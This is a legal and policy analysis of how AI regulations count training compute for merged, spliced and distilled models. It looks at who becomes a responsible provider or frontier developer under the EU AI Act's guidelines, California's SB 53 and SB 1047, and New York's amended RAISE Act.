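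Developers of merged models could often make a good case. If the simple sum applied to the average of three fine-tunes, the developer could show that the merged model performs about as well as its parents, which are all under the threshold. The developer could add that 1.2 × 10^25 of the 1.83 × 10^25 operations are repeat counts of the same run. Someone who merged older models, each trained with a little over 10^25 operations, could argue that the most advanced models are now well ahead. The Commission accepts that the level of high-impact capabilities will change over time.

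Contesting the classification is still a poor substitute for a clear counting rule. The provider's duties continue until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again. A large company can cope with this, but a small team that averaged three downloaded models may prefer not to release the merged model in the EU.

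The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if it concludes from the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it gives new reasons.

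This power, called designation, protects against compute counts that are too low, whether because a developer counted only three quarters of each parent's compute or because a student model's count included none of its teacher's, but it works only if somebody notices the model. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider passed the threshold and failed to notify. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model qualified, and the provider may be fined.

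### Enforcement and the calls for a higher threshold

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers who put a model on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply, and the extension covers the model's whole lifecycle. A company that merges fine-tunes of its own 2024 model therefore seems to keep the extra time, but someone else who merged the same weights in 2026 and became the provider of a new model would not get it.

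The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a very small company faces a maximum fine of €15 million. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

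The evaluation unit had a reported 36 staff days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A unit of 36 people is unlikely to reconstruct the ancestry of many merged models, so it will depend heavily on what providers report.

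The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no marks. The amendment responds to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

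The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when the threshold needs updating to reflect the state of the art. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi described the threshold as based on 2023 technology and expected tens of models to pass it within months.

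Heim and co-authors recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 now captures previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would be above 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which would make it hard for a regulator to plan staffing under the current threshold. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also discuss tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute.

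The main argument against raising the threshold is that algorithmic progress lets models reach a given ability with less compute, so a higher threshold would miss even more of them. Heim and co-authors acknowledge this, but they would rather deal with such models through other powers, such as designation, than lower the threshold and bring in many old models. Their argument is reasonable for models trained from scratch, but for merged and distilled models it relies heavily on designation, which depends on a small staff finding the right models.

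A higher threshold would not settle how to count shared ancestors either. When a model is an average of three light fine-tunes of one base, counting the base once puts it under the threshold and counting it three times puts it over if the base took between a third of the threshold and the whole of it. That range is now about 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^26, it would be about 3.3 × 10^25 to 10^26, which includes the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, at 3.6 × 10^25. An average of three of that model's fine-tunes is over today's threshold by either count. With a threshold of 10^26, it would be well under if the base is counted once and just over, at 1.08 × 10^26, if it is counted three times.

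Fewer companies can afford to train a base model that large, so fewer merges would be in doubt. But the Commission could remove the doubt at any threshold by adding a sentence to paragraph 121 of the guidelines, which it can amend without changing the Act.

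## When someone who merges models becomes a provider in the EU

A merged model's compute total determines whether regulators presume that it poses systemic risk, but not who is responsible for it. The AI Act places its duties on the model's provider, which Article 3(3) defines as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Someone who merges models purely for private use has no duties, but may have them after uploading the result to a public repository if the upload is part of a commercial activity, which can include giving the model away.

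It remains unclear whether a person who merges other people's models has developed a new model or only altered an existing one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants: someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes. Recital 97 only acknowledges that people can modify models into new ones.

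### The significant-change test and the one-third criterion

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who changes a model and is not acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission drew on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

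The Commission added an indicative criterion that is easier for modifiers to check. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If that model has 70 billion parameters, a modifier would have to train it on about 4.8 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold.

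If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission provides a fallback threshold. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The lower fallback can be much stricter than the usual threshold. A developer who fine-tunes the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model with 10^23 FLOP uses a twentieth of the usual threshold but three times the fallback. By this criterion, that developer would become a provider only because the original's compute was unknown.

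The Commission chose a relative threshold because it expects modifiers to train a model on more data. The same extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed line would treat large models more strictly. Suppose the original provider trained a model with P parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains it on E more. The modifier's share of the original compute is

(6 × P × E) / (6 × P × D) = E / D

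The number of parameters cancels out, so the criterion is in effect a limit on data. A modifier exceeds it by training on more than a third as much data as the original provider did.

This reasoning doesn't fit merging. A merge uses no data, so E is zero whether the merged model is nearly identical to one parent or very different from all of them. Averaging three 70-billion-parameter models takes about 3.5 × 10^11 operations, which is less than one five-trillionth of the 2 × 10^24 threshold and about one 95-billionth of the lower fallback. No plain merge will come near any of these thresholds unless the compute spent searching for a good merge recipe also counts.

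Splicing can come closer to the thresholds if the stacked model needs further training to repair it. Stacking three quarters of the layers from each of two 70-billion-parameter models gives a model with about 105 billion parameters, and training it on 100 billion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That exceeds the lower fallback threshold but is only about 3% of the threshold that applies when the original model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

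Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who are compliance professionals, warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the compute criterion may miss changes that take little compute but substantially alter a model's risks. They write that people raised this weakness during the public consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged it. Another response to the draft guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports compute as an imperfect measure for now but proposes a capability-based test as an alternative.

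Endal and colleagues also stress that the significant-change test takes priority over the one-third criterion, so in principle someone could become a provider with almost no new compute. Averaging three light fine-tunes of one chatbot will probably produce a model that behaves much like them. But subtracting the weight changes that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests might change its systemic risk significantly while leaving its abilities intact.

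### Which parent is the original model

The one-third criterion compares a modification with "the original model", in the singular. A merged model has at least two parents, and the guidelines have no rule for choosing between them. The choice matters a great deal if the modification includes the compute used to train the other parents, but not if it includes only the merging operations, which use negligible compute compared with training any parent.

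Suppose someone joins two unrelated models as experts, one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^24. The merged model is the same whichever one is treated as the original, but the share of compute added is different. If the larger model is the original, the smaller one adds 22% of the original's compute, which is under a third. If the smaller model is the original, the larger one adds 450%.

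There is a reasonable argument for including the other parent's compute. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model noticeably and involve a significant amount of data. It also expects that the original provider could not foresee how the modification would change systemic risk, at least where the original model already has such risk. Adding another company's entire model can meet all of these expectations. For the cumulative total, paragraph 121 already counts the compute used to produce the weights that go into a merge.

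But the criterion covers compute "used for the modification", which more naturally means the compute the modifier used. The other parent's developer trained it for different reasons, perhaps years earlier. Paragraph 121 covers a model's total compute and does not extend to a modifier's share. Counting the other parent's training would also create a practical difficulty. A modifier who becomes a provider must publish a summary of the data used for the modification, so they would have to summarize data they had never seen, although they could often point to the summary that the parent's provider must publish.

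If the Commission wanted to count the other parents, it would need to leave out the compute of shared ancestors. In the earlier average of three fine-tunes, each parent has a total of 6.1 × 10^24. Counting the other two in full would make the modification 200% of the original, and nearly everyone who averages fine-tunes would become a provider. Counting only the training that the original does not share gives 2 × 10^23, or about 3%. A workable rule would treat the largest parent as the original and add up the distinct training behind the others. Someone who joins two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 each would then become a provider, but someone who averages light fine-tunes would not. The current wording does not support this rule well, so the Commission would have to write it into the guidelines.

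### Models above the threshold with no one over a third

When the original model already has systemic risk, the one-third criterion leaves its provider responsible for small modifications. That provider has to assess the model's risks anyway. The European Commission justifies the criterion by saying that larger modifications change those risks in ways the provider could not reasonably foresee, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. This arrangement fails when every parent model is below 10^25 FLOP, because nobody had to assess the parents for systemic risk.

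The simplest example is the earlier pair of unrelated models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that were joined as experts. Their combined training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the person who joined them used almost no compute.

The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose three companies modify a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one after another, and each spends 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP on further training.

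| Stage | Compute added | Total so far | A third of the model being modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | n/a |
| First modifier | 1.9 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Second modifier | 1.9 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Third modifier | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Together the modifiers use 95% as much compute as the original developer, and the last of them takes the model over the threshold. But none uses more than a third of the original's compute, whether "the original" means the first model or the one each company received. If it means the one each company received, the limit rises with each modification, and two modifiers who each use just under a third could bring the total to almost 1.07 × 10^25.

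The three companies could also each train their own copy of the base in parallel, and a fourth person could merge the copies by averaging them. The total is again 1.17 × 10^25, even if the shared base counts only once, and the fourth person takes it over the threshold without doing any training.

The European Commission's April 2025 consultation draft would have covered some of these cases. Someone who modified a model without systemic risk would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original's compute and the modification's compute added up to more than 10^25 FLOP, provided they knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Commission's reason was that otherwise no one would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks.

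This rule would have covered the third modifier in the table, who adds 1.9 × 10^24 to a model at 9.8 × 10^24. It might not have covered the two models joined as experts, since it too referred to a single original model and to the compute used to modify it. The final guidelines omit the rule and describe systemic-risk duties for modifiers only where the original model was already classified as having systemic risk.

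### Who holds the systemic-risk duties

On a literal reading of the guidelines, the merged model has no provider. The modifiers are not providers because none of them crossed the one-third line, and the original company is the provider only of its own model, which is under the threshold. So although the merged model is over the threshold and regulators presume that it has high-impact capabilities, no one has to notify the Commission or assess the risks.

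The European Commission's summary in its *General FAQ* encourages this reading. According to the FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's compute. That is firmer than the guidelines, which treat the figure as indicative. The removal of the draft's rule also helps a modifier argue that the Commission considered these cases and decided to leave them out.

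The other reading is based on the Act itself. Under Article 3(3), anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name is its provider, and merging two models into a third plausibly counts as developing a model. Article 51 applies the 10^25 presumption to every general-purpose model, with no exception for models made from others. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, so they cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes.

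The guidelines' significant-change test can also make a modifier a provider. The test covers, among other things, changes in systemic risk, and a model whose training compute rises from below 10^25 FLOP to above it is newly presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A modifier could object that crossing the threshold proves nothing about the model's behavior. This is a fair objection, but a provider can raise it by contesting the classification.

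The second reading is better. The literal reading would also undermine the Commission's power to designate models, because designation imposes duties on a model's provider and would achieve little if the model had no provider. It would also let companies avoid the systemic-risk duties by dividing a training run into steps of less than a third, even though all the compute still counts under paragraph 121.

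But the second reading can be hard on individuals. The person who averages the three copies did none of the training, may not know the totals, and would have to assess the systemic risks of a model that passed the threshold because of other people's work. The draft at least protected modifiers who could not reasonably know the original's compute. A modifier who was fined after relying on the *General FAQ* would have good reason to complain.

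Fines may be unlikely at first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes further questions and answers that the AI Office published in 2026. The Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. Under the answers, responsibility for a modified model depends on how much it was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. This leaves more room for judgment than a fixed fraction of compute. Someone who merges models and offers the result to the public plainly has control over it.

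### Companies that merge their own models

This uncertainty doesn't affect a company that merges fine-tunes of its own base model, because the European Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. That lifecycle includes work done by others on the provider's behalf, so hiring a contractor to do the merge doesn't make it a downstream modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, emphasizes that the one-third criterion applies only to downstream actors.

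The company is already the provider, so it has to keep its documentation up to date and include the merge in its running compute total. If the model has systemic risk, the company also has to keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. If one company had carried out all four stages in the table, it would have had to notify the Commission once it expected the total to pass 10^25, but on the literal reading, three independent modifiers can produce the same weights without having to notify anyone.

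The April draft treated original providers and outside modifiers more alike. A provider's own changes could create a "distinct model" if they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties, and modifiers faced the same two thresholds. Each was a third of a fixed threshold in the draft, not a third of the original model's compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the final guidelines therefore raised the modifier's threshold for ordinary duties by a factor of 600. A developer who fine-tunes that model with 10^23 FLOP would have been a provider under the draft but isn't now, provided the original's compute is known. Plain merges use far less compute than the thresholds in either version.

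Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. Someone who downloads several models and averages them controls the resulting weights, so the merge is almost certainly their modification.

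### What the new provider has to do

Becoming a provider is a modest burden if the model poses no systemic risk. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, so the documentation has to describe only what changed, and the copyright policy and public summary of training data have to cover only the data used to make the change. A plain merge uses no such data, so the paperwork could be little more than a list of the parent models and their mixing proportions. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless they qualify for the open-source exemption.

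Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach in which a business keeps records of every modification, even when it may not have to. This makes sense for merging because the records are short and take almost no effort to keep.

The systemic-risk duties are harder to limit to the modification. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission stated that these duties would extend beyond the modification and that the modifier would have to assess the whole model anew, using whatever information about the original was available. The final guidelines omit this and require the modifier to meet the obligations for models with systemic risk. Assessing only the averaging step would not make sense, because the risks come from what the finished model can do.

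### Measuring the change directly

A regulator could also test whether the merged model behaves differently from its parents. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes ways to do this. It does not simply borrow the Act's rule for modified high-risk systems, because that rule depends partly on a system's intended purpose and a general-purpose model has none.

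Their preferred method scores each model in four broad cognitive domains. The tester adds up the absolute differences between the original model's scores and the modified model's. If the total exceeds a set limit, the regulator could treat the modified model as new.

This measure suits successive modifiers because the differences add up unless the changes cancel out. Suppose the limit is 1 point and each of three companies raises one of the scores by 0.4. Each company stays under the limit when its model is compared with the previous one, but the last model is 1.2 points from the first. A regulator who always compared the latest model with the first would notice the change.

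It could also help when a merged model has several parents, because a tester can compare the model with each parent without deciding which is the original. If one parent scores 5 and 2 in two domains, the other scores 2 and 5, and the merged model scores 4 in both, the merged model differs from each parent by 3 points in total.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing models' answers to individual questions, with a correction for agreement by chance, because two models can have the same overall scores and still get different questions right. They think broad scores are better for general-purpose models, but comparing individual answers would be more useful for detecting a narrow change, such as new knowledge about a dangerous subject. They acknowledge that a model's risk can change even when its abilities do not, and leave measuring its tendencies to future work.

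The study treats compute as a possible substitute for these tests, but only if experiments show that it reliably predicts the change in behavior. Before setting a compute limit, researchers would apply one modification method at various strengths to several models and measure how much each model changed. The study's list of modifications is not meant to be complete and does not include merging. The closest entry is quantization, which also needs no training. The study measures quantization by how strongly the developer applied it, not by compute. For a merge that averages weights, a comparable measure might be the mixing proportions or the distance between the merged weights and those of the nearest parent.

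The study leaves policymakers to set the limit and describes the testing as potentially "moderately burdensome". That burden would be out of proportion to the work of merging, because running a model on a single test question takes more computation than averaging three models.

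## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 puts a compute test for who is a regulated developer in the statute itself, whereas the EU's compute test for who becomes a provider appears only in non-binding guidelines. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses training compute to define frontier models and, separately, frontier developers. A merged model can therefore be a frontier model because of the compute used to train its parent models, while the person who merged it is not a frontier developer and has no duties.

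### What counts toward 10^26 operations

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code sets SB 53's compute threshold and defines what counts toward it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the online AI law archive AGORA, reproduces the enacted text. Subdivision (i)(1) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under subdivision (i)(2), the total includes "the original training run", along with later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

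That paragraph does not require the developer modifying a model to have carried out the original training run. The words "the developer applies" come after the modifications and most naturally describe only those. So if a company fine-tunes a downloaded model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the original run seems to count, which would make the result a frontier model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also thinks the statute supports this reading. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* both describe the total as cumulative but don't discuss models that one developer trains and another modifies.

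Subdivision (i)(1) depends on how much compute a model "was trained using", whoever paid for it, which suggests that the original run counts. A company that wanted to leave that run out could point to the phrase "the developer" in paragraph (2), because SB 53 defines "frontier developer" but not "developer". The phrase may refer to a single company that trains a model and keeps working on it, in which case paragraph (2) would only stop that company from leaving fine-tuning out of its total.

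Training done by an intermediate developer is harder to classify. Suppose one company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company trains it further with 5 × 10^25, and a third person averages the resulting model with a lightly fine-tuned copy of the same base. If "the developer" means the third person, the second company's training is neither part of the original run nor a modification that the developer applied. The merged model's total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP without that training and 1.1 × 10^26 with it. The higher figure is more convincing because subdivision (i)(2) lists what the total must include and does not exclude anything else.

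The paragraph also uses the singular for both "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model". California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural, so this wording probably doesn't prevent counting several parents. Two unrelated models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, joined as experts, would then count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a strictly singular reading, the developer could count only one parent, even though the combined model contains weights from both training runs.

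When the parents are fine-tunes of one base, there was only one original training run, so the singular wording favors counting the shared base once. If the base took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and each of two fine-tunes added 10^24, a model made by averaging their weights would then count as 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and would not be a frontier model. Adding the parents' totals would count the base twice, giving 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP and making the merged model a frontier model.

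Whether a merge is a "material modification" matters less than it might seem. SB 53 does not define "material". The phrase ends a list that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both involve gradient steps. Courts often limit a general phrase in that position to things that resemble the listed examples, so one could argue that it excludes plain averaging. But "material" more naturally refers to how much the model changes. A merge that gives a mathematics model good programming skills would qualify, while one that leaves a model almost identical to its parent might not.

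Whether or not averaging counts as a listed change, it adds only a few operations per parameter. The distinction would affect the total only if a court held that a model changed in an unlisted way no longer had an original training run. An exact copy of a large model would then be above the threshold, but averaging it slightly would reduce its counted compute to almost zero.

### Who is a frontier developer

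Under subdivision (h), a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on that model to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). On a narrow reading, only the person's own compute counts. Averaging two downloaded models involves no training and almost no compute, while fine-tuning a downloaded model is training but usually takes far fewer than 10^26 operations.

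A broader reading relies on the cross-reference to subdivision (i), which includes the original training run in the compute count. The person could then be said to have "used" all the compute that subdivision (i) counts, including what someone else used to train the original weights. The strongest support for this reading is practical. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build on open-weight models and deploy something at or near the frontier with little oversight.

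The wording still favors the narrow reading. If inherited compute were enough, the definition could have ended after "a frontier model", because every frontier model is by definition trained with more than 10^26 operations. The extra condition about what "the person has used" is redundant unless it excludes people who used less.

The legislature's findings support this too. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", and it acknowledged that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft includes a statement of the bill's aims, which describes the targets as companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and are spending hundreds of millions of dollars. That draft differed from the final law, so the statement deserves only modest weight.

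Curl's example of overreach depends on the broader reading. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Curl suggests that Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the base model had passed the threshold. But Curl does not discuss the condition about the person's own compute, and Airbnb would fall far short of it on the narrow reading.

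The narrow reading leaves the gap that comes with counting only new compute. If two companies each put 9 × 10^25 FLOP into the same model, it would be a frontier model at 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company would be a frontier developer. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together but has no similar rule for their compute, so even two subsidiaries of one group could try to split training this way. A court might find that the parent company initiated the whole run and used all of the compute.

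### The $500 million test

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which are frontier developers whose annual gross revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A bank with revenues of $50 billion that merges downloaded models is therefore not a large frontier developer unless it also meets the compute condition for being a frontier developer.

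Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basics such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

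Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). So even on the broader reading, a small team that merged two models would have to do little more than publish a short web page and report incidents, and would not face these fines.

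### Averaging two fine-tunes of a large base

Suppose a company trains a base model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. Two other teams each fine-tune a copy with 10^24 FLOP, and someone averages the two copies. Counting only the compute used for the averaging gives about zero. Counting only the largest parent gives 2.01 × 10^26, counting both parents but their shared base once gives 2.02 × 10^26, and adding the parents' full totals gives 4.02 × 10^26. The merged model is over the threshold under every method that includes inherited compute, however the shared base is counted, and the duties depend on who did the averaging.

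| Who averages the copies | If only the person's own compute counts | If inherited compute also counts |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the base | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| A hobbyist or small team | No duties | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
| A company with revenues over $500 million that has never trained a frontier model | No duties | Large frontier developer, all duties |
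| Another company that has trained its own frontier model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The last row follows from the wording of the transparency duty, which applies when "a frontier developer" deploys a new frontier model, whether or not that developer trained it. A company that has already trained a frontier model would therefore have to publish a report on a merge of other people's fine-tunes, while a company that has not could release the same weights without a report.

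Under SB 53, the company that trained the base model has to publish a report when it releases the weights, because "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or for combination with other software. The blog post *More on SB 53* questions whether the company also has duties when outsiders modify the model, since the phrase "substantially modified version" could include changes by someone unconnected to the original developer.

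The best reading is that the frontier developer that deploys the modified version must publish the report. The original company does not deploy a merge that a stranger uploads, so if the stranger is not a frontier developer, nobody has to publish a report, even though the merged model is a frontier model. Incident reports have the same problem, because a frontier developer must file them only for "its frontier models". A member of the public can still report an incident with the merged model to the Office of Emergency Services.

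A large company has some freedom in how it treats its own merges. Its framework must describe how the company decides when it has modified a model enough to need new disclosures. The company could reasonably state that adding a new skill by merging requires a new report, but that averaging the last few saved versions of a training run does not.

### What SB 1047 would have done

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with derivatives much more directly. The enrolled text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

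Below that limit, the altered copy could be a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for it. The developer's safety protocol had to include tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company planning to publish its model's weights would have had to consider what other people might make from them.

Merging models could not have made someone a developer under SB 1047, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data", and merging uses no data. A merged model would have fitted other categories of derivative. One covered copies with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, and the bill counted changing a model's capabilities "by any means" as modification. Another covered copies combined with other software, and the bill elsewhere treated "other models" as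 a kind of other software. The average of the two fine-tunes of the 2 × 10^26 base would therefore probably have been a derivative, and the company that trained the base would have been responsible for it.

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations with no separate cost test. The enrolled bill added a $10 million cost test and repeated that figure in its definition of a derivative. Taken literally, the definition had the odd result that a fine-tune below the compute limit was a derivative only if it cost more than $10 million.

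If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a fine-tune of 10^24 costs about $1 million, so the literal wording would have excluded the fine-tunes that the category seems meant to cover. It is more sensible to read the $10 million as describing the limit, so that a fine-tune within the limit remains a derivative. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* summarized the rule this way, saying that the fine-tuner was responsible at $10 million or more and the original developer was responsible below that.

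SB 1047 would have placed responsibility for a merge on a company with the money and knowledge to assess it, but that company would have answered for changes it neither made nor approved. If someone merged covered models from two companies, the result would have been a derivative of both, and the definitions did not divide responsibility between the companies. SB 53 dropped the category of derivatives, so the original company has no duties for a merge made by someone else, and the person who made the merge usually has none either.

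### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some models that another model had helped to train. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to change it. FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes two alternative definitions of a frontier model in the signed text. One required more than 10^26 operations and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, compute costs above $100 million.

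The other definition applied to models that a developer made by distilling a frontier model. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives its cost threshold as $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24, so the law could have covered a student model with a twentieth of the usual compute. No one would have had to decide how much of the teacher's training to attribute to the student. The definition applied only to distillation, but a model made by averaging two frontier models would have fallen below the $5 million threshold anyway, because averaging costs almost nothing.

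The amendment removed this definition before the law took effect. Lawmakers introduced it on January 6, 2026, and the governor signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the New York State Senate's text of bill A. 9449, the amendment replaces the original article with one that copies California's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" almost word for word. The federal FRONTIER Act uses similar wording. The amended New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

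New York's law is therefore as unclear about merges as California's, and it no longer has a special rule for distilled models. In December 2025, Curl suggested that California might need to count a teacher model's compute to stop developers from using distillation to stay under the threshold. New York removed its distillation rule a month later.

New York's text defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The two companies that each put 9 × 10^25 FLOP into one model could therefore count as a single person that had used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make them a frontier developer. SB 1047 defined a person in the same way, but SB 53's list of definitions does not include the term. New York's definition would not cover a stranger who averages two public fine-tunes, since downloading someone's model is not acting in concert with them.

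Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is stricter in other ways. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years.

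One provision about those statements penalizes "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, although the Act defines "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model." A regulator could try to apply the provision to a company that merges other people's models, but the argument would be weak because only large frontier developers have to file. The Act also has a section on rulemaking authority, which may let New York clarify such points faster than another amendment would.

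### The review of California's definitions

Only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Under section 22757.14, the Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year but can only make recommendations, although Curl writes that it can update the definition.

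The California Department of Technology's first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the due date but no filed report. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2026 legislative session is over, so any change based on the report will come in 2027 at the earliest.

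The statute directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that people can apply before they train or deploy a model, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict for merged models. Counting only a person's own compute is simple and gives that person an answer in advance, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Counting inherited compute lets outsiders start from any published figure for the parent model, but the person merging the models may not know how much compute went into them.

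Curl proposes a compromise in which California would count all of a model's compute, whoever used it, but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. Google and Microsoft would be covered, but Airbnb would not. The definition would also exclude hobbyists who merge models and include an AI company whose products are built on a merged frontier model. Curl admits that the proposal has ambiguities, and "substantial" would certainly cause arguments, but it addresses who should be responsible more directly than a compute figure does.

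The question of how to count compute will arise more often as more models pass the threshold. Crowell's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

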